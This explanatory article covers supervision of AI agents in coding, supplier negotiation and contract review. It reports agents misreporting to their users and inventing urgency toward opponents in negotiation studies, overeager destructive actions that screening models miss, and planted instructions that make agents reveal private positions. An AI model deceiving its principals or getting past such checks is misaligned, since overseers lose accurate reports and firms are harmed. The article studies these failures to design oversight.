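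Miss rates also depend heavily on the work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests with a clear goal but a vague target, scope or level of risk. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the screening model, because the rules let edits to project files through. Among the 160 actions it screened, the model missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, tested the screening model on invented attacks, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

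| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic's changes | 7% |
| Planted commands in the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Vague requests, tested by Ji and colleagues | 81% |

The tests used different versions of auto mode, so the type of work doesn't fully explain the different results. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the workloads differed. A manufacturer can still learn from the last row. A screening model can check an offer against "one order of 50,000, at €4.00 to €4.60", but it has very little to check against if the instruction is "Sort out the brackets".

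### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. The grading model scored harm from 0 to 10, with 0 being something like overwriting a scratch file. The cut-off for serious harm was 7, something like deleting rows from a live database. Manual sessions did worse at every level of severity.

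But users may have chosen their mode based on how dangerous the work was. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes switching auto mode off and checking each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions include more of the work that could cause serious harm, so they would show more harm than auto mode sessions even if the screening model did nothing.

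The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people who keep manual approval may be more careful than average, which would make their sessions safer. Vorwerck also reports that Claude has worked nine times longer between interruptions since auto mode became the default. If auto mode sessions contain more steps, each session has more chances to go wrong, which makes a lower rate of harm more impressive. The two percentages aren't enough to determine which of these effects is larger.

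Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what fraction of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they hypothetically flagged 1% of manual sessions and 4% of auto mode sessions, there would be 63 sessions with serious harm per 100,000 under manual approval and 96 per 100,000 under auto mode, reversing the published ranking. Flagging rates could differ this way if, for instance, the systems often flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked something.

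If the model grading the sessions tends to miss the same harms as the screening model, it will undercount the harm that auto mode lets through. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used could check for this.

Randomly assigning users to a mode would be the best way to find the cause. The change of default on 14 August 2026 is a weaker but useful substitute, because many users moved to auto mode without choosing it. Anthropic could compare harm across all those users' sessions before and after that date, allowing for other changes to the product and its models.

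### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, released in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask before using the network or changing files elsewhere. When Auto-review is on, a second Codex agent answers those requests in the user's place.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, users would have had to review all 720 requests.

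OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, reveals several differences from auto mode:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model judges | Actions that no rule has already settled | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
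| Repeated refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session bring back approval prompts | Three in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's turn |
| If the user disagrees | The user can approve a blocked action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |

The designs differ most in what the second model reads. OpenAI's reviewer can see where the agent got a job number and can look up missing facts, but it is also exposed to the agent's explanations and to any instructions planted in the results. Anthropic's own model performed worse on the overeager actions when it was given this extra material.

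The published error rates aren't enough to show which design is safer. Auto-review refused 90.3% of dangerous overeager actions in OpenAI's test, which used synthetic cases, while auto mode refused 83% in Anthropic's test, which used real ones. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. Since users approve almost everything, Auto-review may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%.

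### When both models miss the same thing

A second model may fail where the first did, since the two may come from the same company and have learned from similar text. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude models to assess reviews by other Claude models, and lists among its limitations that such evaluators can favour output resembling their own.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate already includes some of this overlap. An agent had actually proposed the 52 overeager actions, so the test measured how often the second model failed after the first one had. The 5.7% miss rate on invented cases doesn't measure this. The screening model usually recognised the danger in the actions it wrongly let through, so its main problem wasn't that it shared the agent's ignorance of danger.

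Trębacz and colleagues argue that using a separate reviewer helps even when the reviewer and the working agent are similar models. The working agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a refusal as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because the agent's requests may look harmless.

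People can also miss the same problems that the models miss. Anthropic's testers stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through.

Using a screening model from another company may not solve the problem if both models lack the same information. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with an agent from one developer and a screening model from another. In each of 102 tasks, an ordinary-looking command started a tool that secretly damaged a file. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent. The command was the same whether the tool was harmful or harmless, so a model that read only the command had little basis for telling them apart.

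Wu and colleagues' remedy is to run each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, record what changes, and show the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses, the software restores the earlier state. Without the report, their reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks, and damage occurred in 17.6% of the harmful ones. With it, those rates fell to 1.0% and 7.8%. The report was less useful to a weaker reviewer, which wrongly blocked far fewer harmless versions than it did without the report but let through somewhat more damage.

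A purchasing agent can't rehearse an email in this way, because the consequences depend on the supplier. But before the message goes out, software can still work out some consequences, such as the total quantity on offer, and pass them to the screening model.

### Evidence from the companies that sell it

Anthropic and OpenAI produced most of the favourable evidence and sell the products it concerns. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, asked for "more independent confirmation" after Anthropic's August results. Sellers' figures can also seem more informative than they are. In Vorwerck's interviews, Gusto reported that roughly 10% of sessions included a block, which the article treats as evidence that the screening model is useful. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if none of the actions were dangerous.

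Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test resistance to planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so the test could show little benefit from screening. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's product, because 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without Auto-review or the sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

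The companies also report weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and OpenAI reports that its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review. Independent work gives more modest support for screening. On 682 coding tasks designed to tempt an agent into harm, Wu and colleagues found harm in 19.7% with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% with no approval step to 44.0% with auto mode. The two setups ran in different software, so screening may not explain the whole difference, and the screening model was not Anthropic's.

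That supports the claim that screening is better than no check, but the claim that it is better than a person still depends on Anthropic's experiment and its flagged sessions. A firm can test the second claim itself by giving its buyer and the screening model the same mix of planted errors and harmless offers.

### From code to commerce and law

Coding suits a screening model unusually well because many dangerous acts have recognisable forms that Anthropic can list, such as deleting a database or sending a password outside the company. Bargaining has fewer such acts, and an email that is correct in every detail can still offend a supplier. In the takeover, the agent's worst error may be reading a clause and failing to list it. That omission involves no dangerous action, so a model that screens actions has nothing to block.

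Much of a buyer's authority can be written down, so a screening model can detect that nobody authorised a two-year commitment without assessing whether the price is good. The buyer still has to judge whether the deal is wise.

Anthropic now offers auto mode well beyond coding, and in October 2026 announced it as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. But its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a web browser agent, advises users to watch closely any work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name, or to consider manual approval. A firm offer to a supplier involves money and a message in the buyer's name. Some customers have set similar limits. For example, a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails and other messages to people.

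Even for programmers, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The March article calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. The August article repeats the advice, although it also reports that testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. That finding is consistent with the advice because the experiment tested routine prompts, not careful review of a few important changes.

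A firm can also combine the two. In auto mode, a rule that requires a prompt still applies, whatever the screening model would have decided. The manufacturer could use such a rule for every binding offer and let the model screen the agent's other messages. If the model missed 17% of bad offers and a careful buyer missed 10%, 1.7% would get past both, provided their mistakes were unrelated. The testers' results suggest the mistakes would overlap somewhat, so the figure would probably be higher.

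## Supervising an agent that negotiates

An email in a negotiation can commit the manufacturer to a price or reveal how much more it would pay. The supplier reacts at once, perhaps within seconds if it uses an agent too, so a buyer who reads the exchange an hour later may find the deal already made. Stopping the agent to ask the buyer is safer, but the supplier can see the delay and draw conclusions from it.

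### What a message can give away

Suppose a supplier would accept €4.40 per bracket, but the agent writes that the manufacturer can't go above €4.60. The supplier now has good reason to hold out for €4.60, which may cost the manufacturer €10,000 on an order of 50,000. A price limit wouldn't catch the message, because €4.60 is inside the band. A check for binding offers wouldn't either, because the agent hasn't offered anything.

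*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent negotiates refunds, bills, deposits and sales for a simulated principal against a scripted opponent. Liu tested 17 models that anyone can download on 1,435 cases each. They revealed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of cases, depending on the model, and all but one revealed the limit more often than they broke it. In one case, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but added that the customer would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, and the two sides settled at $145.

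Once the scripted opponent learns the limit, it offers exactly that and does not change its offer. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available gain against this opponent, but none of it when the agent included one extra sentence stating its limit. Liu also added such a sentence to the messages of two language models. In cases where they reached a deal with or without the sentence and hadn't already revealed the limit, adding it reduced their share of the gain by about 30 percentage points. These losses are worst cases, since current AI opponents often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. The 17 models had at most 120 billion parameters and ran with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may reveal their limits less often.

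Reaching a deal is poor evidence that the agent behaved well. Of the 13,755 agreements in the test, 48% involved a price beyond the limit, a step without the required approval, or an improper disclosure. Liu tried a software guard on binding steps with one model. It prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements but not the improper disclosures, because it didn't check the messages. The manufacturer therefore needs to check what a message reveals as well as what it commits the firm to.

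A company can also keep its most sensitive figure, the real price limit, from the agent. If the agent's instructions contain a working limit of €4.45 and only the surrounding software holds the real limit of €4.60, the agent can't reveal the real one. The buyer then has to decide on any price between the two, and a supplier that learns the working limit still gains useful information.

A pause for human approval may reveal information to the supplier. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, point out that delay and signalling are central to the theory of bargaining with private information. If the agent answers every email within a minute but takes four hours after a supplier asks for €4.62, the supplier may guess that the figure is close to a limit and that a person is considering it. The agent could avoid this by replying to every supplier at the same two times each day, whether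 or not the buyer had to approve anything. This is an inference from the theory, not a measured effect. Fixed reply times would also slow the negotiation, since six replies from the agent would take three days.

### The GAIA design

*GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025) proposes rules for agents that negotiate. Its opening scenario is a manufacturer whose agent handles 20 supplier negotiations at once. The agent may ask questions, summarise options and draft non-binding proposals, but a person must approve anything that commits the firm.

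An authority limit sets out what the agent may do without asking. In one example, a purchasing agent may discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 but must escalate if the supplier requests $62,000. The limit also covers wording, so the agent may write that the firm is exploring options, but not that it will order 500 units by Friday.

Applying the price rule literally would send the manufacturer's buyer many needless alerts, because suppliers often start with high prices. If 12 of the 20 bracket quotes came in above €4.60, the buyer would receive 12 alerts on the first day, even though the agent could have answered each quote with a counter-offer. The buyer's decision matters only once these suppliers refuse to lower their prices and no other supplier's quote is within the band.

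The agent has to collect enough facts before it bargains. This is meant to stop it from naming a price before it has established what the price covers. The software calculates the share of required facts that the agent has found. Zhao and Li suggest 70% as the usual threshold for starting to bargain and 85% for being ready to commit. In a hiring example, the agent has found four of the six required facts, or 67%, so it has to ask at least one more question before it can bargain.

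An agent can meet a percentage threshold while missing an important fact. If the bracket purchase has ten required facts and the gate is set at 70%, the agent may start bargaining with three missing, and one of them could be whether the supplier quotes per bracket or per hundred. Zhao and Li allow a firm to give important facts more weight. But a single missing fact then prevents bargaining only if it carries more than 30% of the total weight, so at most three facts can do this. A short list of facts that must all be known would be simpler.

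Pactum (2026), which makes negotiating agents for large companies, announced a related tool, already on sale, that checks each purchase request for completeness and compliance with company policy before any agent contacts a supplier.

GAIA's software also checks every draft before it is sent. If it finds binding language, it rewrites the draft in tentative terms and asks for approval. If the draft exceeds an authority limit, it asks for approval without rewriting the draft. Zhao and Li warn that software trained to recognise commitment phrases may miss paraphrases. For example, "Please start production on Monday" contains no promise to buy, but a supplier could reasonably treat it as an order.

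This check doesn't look for replies that reveal a price limit, and GAIA's advice would produce one. When someone asks for $65,000, Zhao and Li suggest replying that the approved range is $50,000 to $60,000. Anyone who reads that has little reason to settle for less than $60,000.

The agent escalates to the person supervising it when it reaches an authority limit, when two or three rounds bring no new information, or when the other side turns hostile or seems to be manipulating it. The negotiation pauses, and the person receives roughly what a good alert contains: the latest messages, the known and missing facts, the limit at risk, and a list of options with their consequences.

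*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) describes software that replaces a forbidden price with the nearest allowed one, without involving a person. If a seller's agent offers $85 and the seller's minimum is $90, the software sends $90. This prevents an unauthorised price, but $90 is the worst price the seller would accept. In the bracket purchase, a draft offer of €4.70 would go to the supplier as €4.60, the manufacturer's maximum, without the buyer having decided to offer it. It would be better to return the draft to the agent with an instruction to stay below its working limit.

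GAIA is a specification that has not been tested in the field. Zhao and Li call it "theory-first" and leave testing to future work. They have no figures on how many alerts it would produce or how many binding messages would get past the draft check.

### When the agent reports to a person

Under GAIA, the person decides based on a summary the agent writes. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when they have somebody to report to.

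Their experiment, PRESENT, runs the same bargaining games with and without a user. When there is no user, the agent starts with a written description of what its principal wants. In the other runs, a second language model plays the principal. It briefs the agent, answers its questions during the talks and decides whether to consent to the deal, but it can't see what the two agents write to each other. Only one side has a user, and the same model negotiates for both sides. The researchers tested eight models on seven games, such as splitting $100 or selling a used car. They ran each combination 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 runs.

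They then ran two more versions. In one, the user briefed the agent at the start and afterwards sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". In the other, the user sent only stock replies throughout.

| User's role | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | n/a | Not possible | 2.6% |
| Stock replies only | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
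| Briefing at the start, then stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Full contact | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Full contact raised payouts by 13.7% on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple sale, where the two sides split a single sum, but there was no gain in two games where players divide several kinds of goods and can both benefit from the right trade. Agents with a user made about five offers instead of three and usually conceded in smaller steps. Their opponents had no user, however, and when the sum is fixed, one side's gain is the other's loss. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't expect the same advantage over a supplier that also supervises its agent.

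Payouts did not improve when the user was passive, and a briefing at the start produced about half of the full gain. The benefit therefore depended on what the user told the agent. Much of the misconduct appeared even when the user contributed nothing, so a buyer who only clicks "approve" may get the false reports without a better price.

Misconduct toward the other side roughly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.5% of runs. Most of it was false statements about the state of the talks, such as overstating how far an offer had moved, though some of these may have been honest mistakes. The rest of the misconduct was invented urgency and promises about things outside the game. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. Agents with a user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents without one. Pan and colleagues didn't count this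 as misconduct because it can be a legitimate tactic.

The 14.3% rate of misconduct toward the user isn't an increase over runs without a user, because in those runs the agent had no user to mislead. Most of this misconduct was misreporting, which occurred in 13.0% of runs. In one sale, the agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller had never said so. Another agent told a passive user that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

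A supervisor who sees only the agent's reports can't detect either of these. If the agent falsely tells the buyer that Supplier 12 has made its final offer, the buyer may approve a price that the agent could still have lowered. The manufacturer's records would then show a careful decision based on the available facts. The price wouldn't reveal the problem either, because misconduct and payout were almost uncorrelated in the experiment.

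The risk depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Terra misreported in 1.3% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 46.0%. If the average of 13% applied independently to each of the manufacturer's 20 negotiations, the chance of at least one false report would be 94%. At GPT-5.6 Terra's rate, it would be 23%.

Showing the user the full exchange didn't make the agents more honest. In a further test with four of the models, misconduct toward the user occurred in 13.9% of runs when the user could read the exchange and 13.4% when it couldn't. A transcript lets someone catch a false report, but the researchers didn't say how often the users noticed one.

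Removing the final consent step lowered the rate to 4.3% and kept nearly all of the payout gain. Pan and colleagues suggest that agents do much of their reporting, and therefore much of their misreporting, when they ask for consent. The manufacturer still needs that step, because without it the agent can close a deal alone. But the misreporting is another reason for the software, rather than the agent, to supply the facts in the approval prompt.

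Language models played all the users, and a real buyer may ask sharper questions or pay less attention. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misconduct. Its labels matched one researcher's well, though not perfectly, on 20 runs.

### Why satisfaction is a poor test

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that a firm can miss problems if it asks its buyers whether they are happy with the deals instead of reading the correspondence. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office market. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and each agent had $100 to spend. After that, nobody could intervene or approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

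Those deals came from a market in which Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. When Opus sold an item in one of these mixed markets and Haiku sold the same item in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Across all four markets, Opus also paid an estimated $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20.

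People with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time.

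Selling an old bike for $38 can seem fair to someone who doesn't know that another agent would have got $65. A satisfaction survey can show that an agent offended someone or bought the wrong thing, but not that it missed a better deal. The survey is even less useful when the buyer relies on the agent to explain why the price was good.

An authority limit wouldn't reveal weak bargaining either. A saving of $2.45 on a $20 item is about 12%. If a weak agent paid €4.60 per bracket and a strong one paid 12% less, the strong one would pay €4.05. Both prices are within the manufacturer's band, but the difference adds up to about €27,500 on the order. The 12% figure comes from second-hand goods traded between colleagues, so it is a poor guide to the gap for metal brackets. The manufacturer would have to measure that gap itself, for example by randomly assigning two models to similar suppliers over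 many purchases and comparing the prices.

In Project Deal, an agent also bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the person already owned, a mistake that one short question would have prevented. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, and the company notes that it doesn't recommend running agents without human involvement in the real world.

### What companies do

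Walmart and the shipping company Maersk have used automated negotiators for several years. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* describes their chatbots as of 2023. Managers and buyers choose the suppliers and define acceptable trade-offs in advance, such as a discount in return for earlier payment. The chatbot then presents the alternatives to the supplier's representative without the buyer's involvement. According to the article, the outcomes are deterministic, with no surprises, because the chatbot works only with those programmed options.

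Walmart kept the stakes low at first. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, its chatbot handled smaller contracts for equipment that Walmart uses, not for the goods it sells. ASCM's *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* reports that the chatbot had precise limits on what it could concede and reached deals with 68% of participating suppliers. Maersk used its chatbot mostly for inland transport, after choosing a supplier for each region, so the chatbot couldn't pick an unsuitable one.

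The two companies later adopted different rules on human approval. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a person at Maersk approves the final agreement. Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms without human approval for low-margin items that it buys often. That is sensible if a mistake on one order is small and can be corrected on the next. Whether or not a person approves the agreement, the company is responsible for mistakes, not the software.

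These arrangements may not transfer to newer agents. A chatbot that offers fixed options can't promise a second year of orders unless somebody has programmed that option. A language model writes its own sentences, so limits once built into the product now need separate checks. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI to negotiate binding terms at scale, while rules for managing the agents still lag behind.

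Some firms widen an agent's authority in stages. Vladimir Keil, who runs the purchasing-agent company Lio, described this in a podcast interview that 鲍 reported in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first, the agent suggests each move and a person approves it. As customers gain confidence, they let it negotiate alone, first on purchases worth a few thousand dollars, then on purchases worth tens or hundreds of thousands. Human specialists stay involved in long-term contracts worth hundreds of millions.

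This is a reasonable way to start, as long as tests with planted errors show that the person is still reading the prompts. Keil also argues that using an imperfect agent carries almost no risk on purchases that nobody negotiated before. That may be true of the price, but an agent negotiating a $40,000 invoice could accidentally commit the firm to a second year, which couldn't happen when the firm simply paid the invoice.

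Published results from these firms are mostly about savings, which range from 3% to 10% for Walmart's chatbot. These savings aren't evidence that supervision works, because a firm can save money on average and still sign some deals it didn't want.

### The bracket purchase from plan to order

To purchase 50,000 brackets, the manufacturer's buyer first approves a plan. The agent may discuss prices up to a working limit of €4.45, but only the buyer can approve a firm offer or an acceptance. Without asking, the agent may raise its offer to any one supplier by at most 20 cents in total. Before it bargains, it must establish the material, the dimensions, the delivery terms and whether the price is per bracket. It replies to suppliers at 11:00 and 16:30.

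The buyer should also check how the plan describes the manufacturer's patience. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a supply contract. Their design could explain some of the variation in how much of the gain each side got, and 90% of that explained variation came from differences in how patient the prompt made each side. An instruction that makes the purchase sound urgent could therefore cost more than a badly chosen opening price. In the same study, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A manufacturer that uses a cheap model should have software calculate the full cost of every proposed deal.

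The software treats events as follows:

| Event | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firm offer or acceptance | Blocks until the buyer answers | It can bind the manufacturer to more than €200,000 |
| Term outside the plan, such as a second order | Blocks | Nobody authorised it, even if the price is good |
| Supplier's document contains planted instructions | Ends that exchange and notifies the buyer at once | Further messages could reveal more |
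| Offers to one supplier have risen by 20 cents | Notifies, and that negotiation waits | The total matters, although each rise looked harmless |
| No remaining supplier will go below €4.60 | Notifies | Only the buyer can change the plan |
| Draft reveals a limit or a rival's quote | Goes back to the agent and onto the daily list | A rule can catch the obvious cases without a person |
| High first quote, refusal to quote or missing fact | Daily list | The agent can deal with it |
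| Quote below €4.00 | Agent checks the specification, then daily list | The supplier may have a different bracket in mind |

The system blocks messages that commit the manufacturer, in line with both the argument from irreversibility and the cost rule. It notifies the supervisor immediately when the agent's next message could make things worse or when the agent can't continue without a decision. Other events can wait until the end of the day, because nothing the agent does in the meantime binds the manufacturer.

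If the rule about revealing limits blocked every draft containing "€4.45", it would also block an ordinary offer at that price. Liu counts a disclosure only when the figure appears in the same sentence as words about a limit or authority, such as "the lowest we can accept". The manufacturer could use a similar rule and add a screening model to look for paraphrases, but a supplier could still infer the limit from the pattern of offers.

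On Monday, the agent emails all 20 suppliers for quotes without alerting the buyer. Three suppliers decline and 12 quote above €4.60, and these replies go on the daily list. One quote is for €438, and the agent asks whether that is the price per hundred.

The quotation from Supplier 15 contains hidden text that tells the buyer's agent to state its best rival offer. The software detects it, ends the exchange and notifies the buyer. PYMNTS describes a similar attack in an international contest between negotiating agents, where one of the best performers used planted instructions to make opponents reveal their private positions. If the software had missed the hidden text, the check on outgoing drafts could still have stopped the disclosure, because it looks for a rival's price regardless of why the agent included it.

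On Tuesday morning, Supplier 7 offers €4.55 with a two-year commitment. The software blocks the agent's draft acceptance, and the buyer refuses the deal at 14:00. The agent declines at 16:30 with its other replies, so Supplier 7 can't tell that the decision waited for a person.

By Thursday, Supplier 12 has come down from €4.58 to €4.50 per bracket and won't go lower. The agent, still working from Monday's instructions, drafts an acceptance for 50,000 brackets, but the production department cut the order to 40,000 on Wednesday. The software compares the draft with the current order and shows the buyer the difference. Without that check, the manufacturer would have bought 10,000 unwanted brackets for €45,000.

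Agents often work from outdated instructions. In Liu's benchmark, the principal sometimes tightened the limit during the talks, and 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 spending limit only at the start. The principal lowers the limit to $10,000 a few days later, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit. The paper recommends confirmation before the final commitment and a cooling-off period in which the principal can withdraw. The manufacturer can require the confirmation on its own, but can count on a cooling-off period only if the supplier or the marketplace has agreed to one.

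The buyer tells the agent to ask Supplier 12 for a price on 40,000 brackets. The supplier quotes €4.54 each, and on Friday the buyer approves an acceptance for €181,600. Over the week, the buyer has received three blocking alerts and one immediate notice. Approving every message would have required 120 prompts.

That leaves time to read some of the correspondence. If the agent misreported something in three of the 20 negotiations, a buyer who read two complete exchanges at random would have a 28% chance of picking at least one of them. Reading five would raise the chance to 60%. For every negotiation, software can compare the prices and dates in the agent's reports with the supplier's emails. It would catch a $48 offer reported as $52, but probably not a false claim that the supplier had refused to go lower, so the buyer still has to read some exchanges in full.

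*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design that sends an exclusive multi-year contract to the head of purchasing but lets routine reorders proceed. Because some problems show only over many purchases, the design also looks for patterns over a quarter, such as the agent repeatedly coming close to revealing confidential information in talks with new suppliers. It can then lower the amount the agent may commit by itself or require a person to review all dealings with new suppliers. The manufacturer could do the same if its daily lists kept showing drafts that the software had sent back for revealing a limit.

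## Supervising an agent that analyses documents

A contract-reading agent's mistake usually stays in a list until somebody relies on it, while a purchasing agent's mistake can reach a supplier within seconds. A lawyer will probably also check the findings better in a finished list than in a stream of single alerts. Most supervision can therefore happen after the agent finishes, provided the list is reviewed before anyone signs, although some problems need a person's attention sooner.

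### What can't wait

An agent that misreads an instruction repeats the mistake in every file. Suppose the lawyer asks for change-of-control clauses and the agent looks only for clauses with that title. Many contracts put the same right under "assignment" or "termination", and the agent misses them all. Correcting the instruction and running the agent again fixes the list, but by then the lawyers may have spent days of the deal's timetable negotiating over the wrong contracts. Checking a small batch early takes little effort and usually prevents this.

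Disclosing privileged material is harder to repair. Privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers from the other side in a lawsuit. A court may order the other side to return a privileged email, but the people who read it still know what it says. *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), by the US law firm Arnold & Porter, treats human review of the AI's privilege decisions as part of the supervising lawyer's professional responsibility. The risk starts before the agent reads anything, because uploading files to a cloud tool gives them to another company. Lawyers should first check whether that company keeps the data or trains models on it.

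A missing set of documents is easy to overlook because the agent's answers about the documents it has can all be right. If the seller never uploaded the contracts of a Polish subsidiary, no check of the other 3,000 contracts will reveal the gap, and the seller may need weeks to find the missing ones. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article for specialists in electronic evidence, suggests using AI to look for such gaps in litigation. The signs include stretches of time with no documents, reports that other files mention but nobody supplied, and papers that appear in public records but not in the collection. The buyer's software can similarly list every large customer in the target's accounts that has no contract among the files.

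### Checking what the system discarded

Lawyers in large lawsuits have used software to sort documents for more than a decade. Each side must hand over the relevant documents from collections far too large to read. The software selects those likely to be relevant and discards the rest, and the lawyers then have to find out how many relevant documents it discarded.

Suppose the software selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents. Lawyers read all 10,000 and find 8,000 relevant. They then read a random 1,500 of the 90,000 discarded documents and find 15 relevant, or 1%. If that rate holds for all 90,000, the software missed about 900 relevant documents. Recall is then 8,000 ÷ 8,900, or about 90%.

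The 1% and the missing 10% are easy to confuse. The 1%, which lawyers call the elusion rate, is a share of the discarded documents, while the 10% is a share of the relevant ones. The difference between them grows when relevant documents are rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 guide for litigators by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. The software selects 8,500, and a sample of 1,500 from the rest contains ten relevant documents. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but recall is about 67%.

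Both estimates are rough because they rest on counts of only 15 and ten documents. In the example with 100,000 documents, the software could plausibly have missed 500 to 1,500 relevant ones, which puts recall between 84% and 94%. In their own example, Ahmadia and colleagues put recall between 41% and 83%. They also point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample containing about 385 relevant documents, not 385 documents in total, as is commonly believed. If 2% of a collection is relevant, lawyers would have to read about 19,000 documents to find that many.

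Here too, 300 checks without an error are still consistent with an error rate of about 1%, which could mean 900 missed documents among 90,000 discarded ones.

Reading only the documents the agent selected can't show whether it discarded relevant ones, however many lawyers read them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two collections with the same selected documents, one where nothing in the discard pile is relevant and another where everything in it is. A lawyer who reads only the selected documents can't tell the two collections apart.

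They also work out how many discarded documents someone has to read. To be 95% sure that fewer than m relevant documents remain among N discarded ones, it is enough to read a random

N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

of them and find none. Suppose the contract-reading agent passes 2,580 contracts as harmless. Ruling out 30 or more missed clauses takes about 245 clean checks, and ruling out five or more takes about 1,160. To rule out even a single one, the lawyers would have to read about 2,450, which is nearly the whole pile. No cleverer method of choosing contracts can improve much on this without further assumptions. Sampling is therefore a cheap way to find a common mistake and a hopeless way to find one disastrous contract.

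How much recall is enough depends on the consequences of missing a document. Ahmadia and colleagues reject the common idea that a review is complete at a fixed recall of 75% or 80%, because US law requires a reasonable search in proportion to the case. A buyer in a takeover doesn't have to satisfy a judge, but it bears the loss from anything the review misses. Recall of 95% is good for the buyer if the missed 5% are photocopier leases, but not if they include the contract with the target's largest customer.

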